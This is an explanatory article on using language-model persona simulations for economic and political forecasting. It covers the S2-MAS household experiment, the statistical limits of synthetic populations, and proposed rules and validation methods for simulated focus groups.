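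*S2-MAS* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a project led from the University of Hong Kong, used survey data to build 500 million household personas with 36 fields each, such as income, debt and education. In its largest experiment, a small language model called YN-mini was used to simulate whether each of 12 million households would borrow for a purchase, once with a price and credit limit of 20,000 yuan and once with 30,000. YN-mini, which the team had trained on 2.9 million survey examples, scores a list of options instead of writing an answer, and it made all 24 million choices in four hours. A separate program then calculated each household's cash and debt for a year.

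This team checked its models against real people. YN-mini correctly predicted 74.6 per cent of survey answers from households it had not trained on, compared with 71.8 per cent for always giving the most common answer. The team also forecast the 2018 spending of 1,060 real households. Each forecast added four simulated months of spending to two thirds of the household's earlier yearly spending. The best model's average error was 2 per cent smaller than the error from assuming that spending would not change, but its average forecast was 19.7 per cent too low. YN-mini's average error was 38 per cent larger than the error from the no-change assumption.

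The two checks covered survey answers and spending, not extreme outcomes. The closest thing to an extreme outcome in the large experiment was defaulting on a loan. Raising the price and credit limit increased the share of households that defaulted by 1.7 percentage points, but neither check tested this result. The accounts are also separate, so one household's default can't weaken a bank or cause a neighbour to lose a job, and the simulation can't produce a financial crisis however many households it has.

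All 2,364,307 simulated households whose decision-maker was 65 or older postponed the purchase under both conditions. In a real population of that size, at least a few would surely have bought something. The team advises testing this pattern against real demand before using it in a forecast. In a smaller trial of the same choice, the results also depended on the language used to describe the households. Raising the price and limit by half increased spending by 17,148 yuan with English descriptions and by 1,194 yuan with Chinese ones.

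### Why more personas don't add information

Suppose a survey of 1,000 dockworkers finds 20 who would defy a court order to return to work. The estimate is 2 per cent, with a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. If a program then uses the survey to generate a million personas, almost exactly 2 per cent of them will defy the order, with a standard error of only 0.014 points. But the real share is as uncertain as before, because the personas add no new data about dockworkers.

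A simulated population may leave out rare kinds of people altogether. If one dockworker in 1,000 would sabotage a crane, there is a 37 per cent chance that a survey of 1,000 dockworkers includes no such person. If it includes none, a million personas copied from it would include none either. The modeller could add saboteurs by hand, but would have to guess how many.

Combinations of attributes cause a similar problem. In MatrAIx's synthetic records, one attribute depends directly on another only where a source reports the connection, and no source covers all 1,290 attributes together. The records may well include an indebted border guard who has lost faith in his government, but the number of such guards depends largely on the modellers' assumptions.

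A modeller can still search a very large file for an unusual combination of traits and test it. For example, a town might test the case of a deaf tourist who has no car. With 12 million households, Li, Wang and colleagues could also compare small groups with little noise from random sampling.

### When to go back to real people

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for political parties that want to simulate focus groups, which are guided discussions among six to ten people. Under these rules, a party that wants to learn how voters form their views by talking to one another needs real voters, whatever the stakes, because simulated voters agree too readily, slip out of their roles and leave out minority views. A party that only wants to compare messages may use a simulation, but it needs better evidence when a mistake could do more damage.

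| What depends on the result | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Internal brainstorming | Personas written in a prompt |
| Small, reversible decisions, such as scheduling | Personas built from data on real voters |
| Paid advertising or the targeting of voters | Personas corrected with real people's answers, then a test on real voters |

Novelli and colleagues derive these rules from principles of regulation and known faults of language models, and have not tried them in a campaign. They consider simulations often unreliable after a scandal, a change of leader or a major shift in policy, when politics may be at a turning point. Their rule for those cases is that the party should return to real groups.

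They also warn against "results shopping", in which a faction commissions simulations until one supports its view. If each simulation has a one in five chance of supporting it, ten simulations have an 89 per cent chance of producing at least one favourable result. A slower danger is that strategists who rely on simulations for several campaigns will lose the skill of interpreting real voters and be without it in a crisis.

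Researchers presented other proposals in April 2026 at PoliSim, a workshop in Barcelona on simulations for policy. Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, argues that greater accuracy alone won't make these simulations trustworthy. Policymakers tend to ask a question and judge the answer, as they would with a chatbot. Chen wants them to vary the conditions and see which ones change the outcome. The flood planners would do this by comparing several wordings of the announcement over many runs. Chen concedes that such exploration can produce false confidence as easily as insight.

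In *SLALOM*, Lee and Seering (2026) propose checking how a simulation reaches its result, since it can reach the right one by an unrealistic route. If 412 dockworkers pledge to strike in both the real port and the simulated one, the simulation may still be wrong about how the pledges built up. In their method, the modeller compares several measurements from throughout a run with real cases. At each stage, the simulated values must fall within a range called a gate, usually two standard deviations either side of the real average.

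Lee and Seering built their gates from recordings of 15 groups of four people, who role-played a product-design team in a series of meetings. A few people did most of the talking at first, and others joined in later. Lee and Seering then scored three invented runs, and their method ranked the most lifelike one first. They have not yet reported a test on an actual simulation.

The method needs detailed records of how similar events unfolded, and Lee and Seering say it can't be used to assess events that branch off sharply from the known sequence. Past strikes might supply gates for an ordinary strike at the port. But the method discards any run that misses a gate, so it could discard the runs in which the strike spreads and brings down the government.
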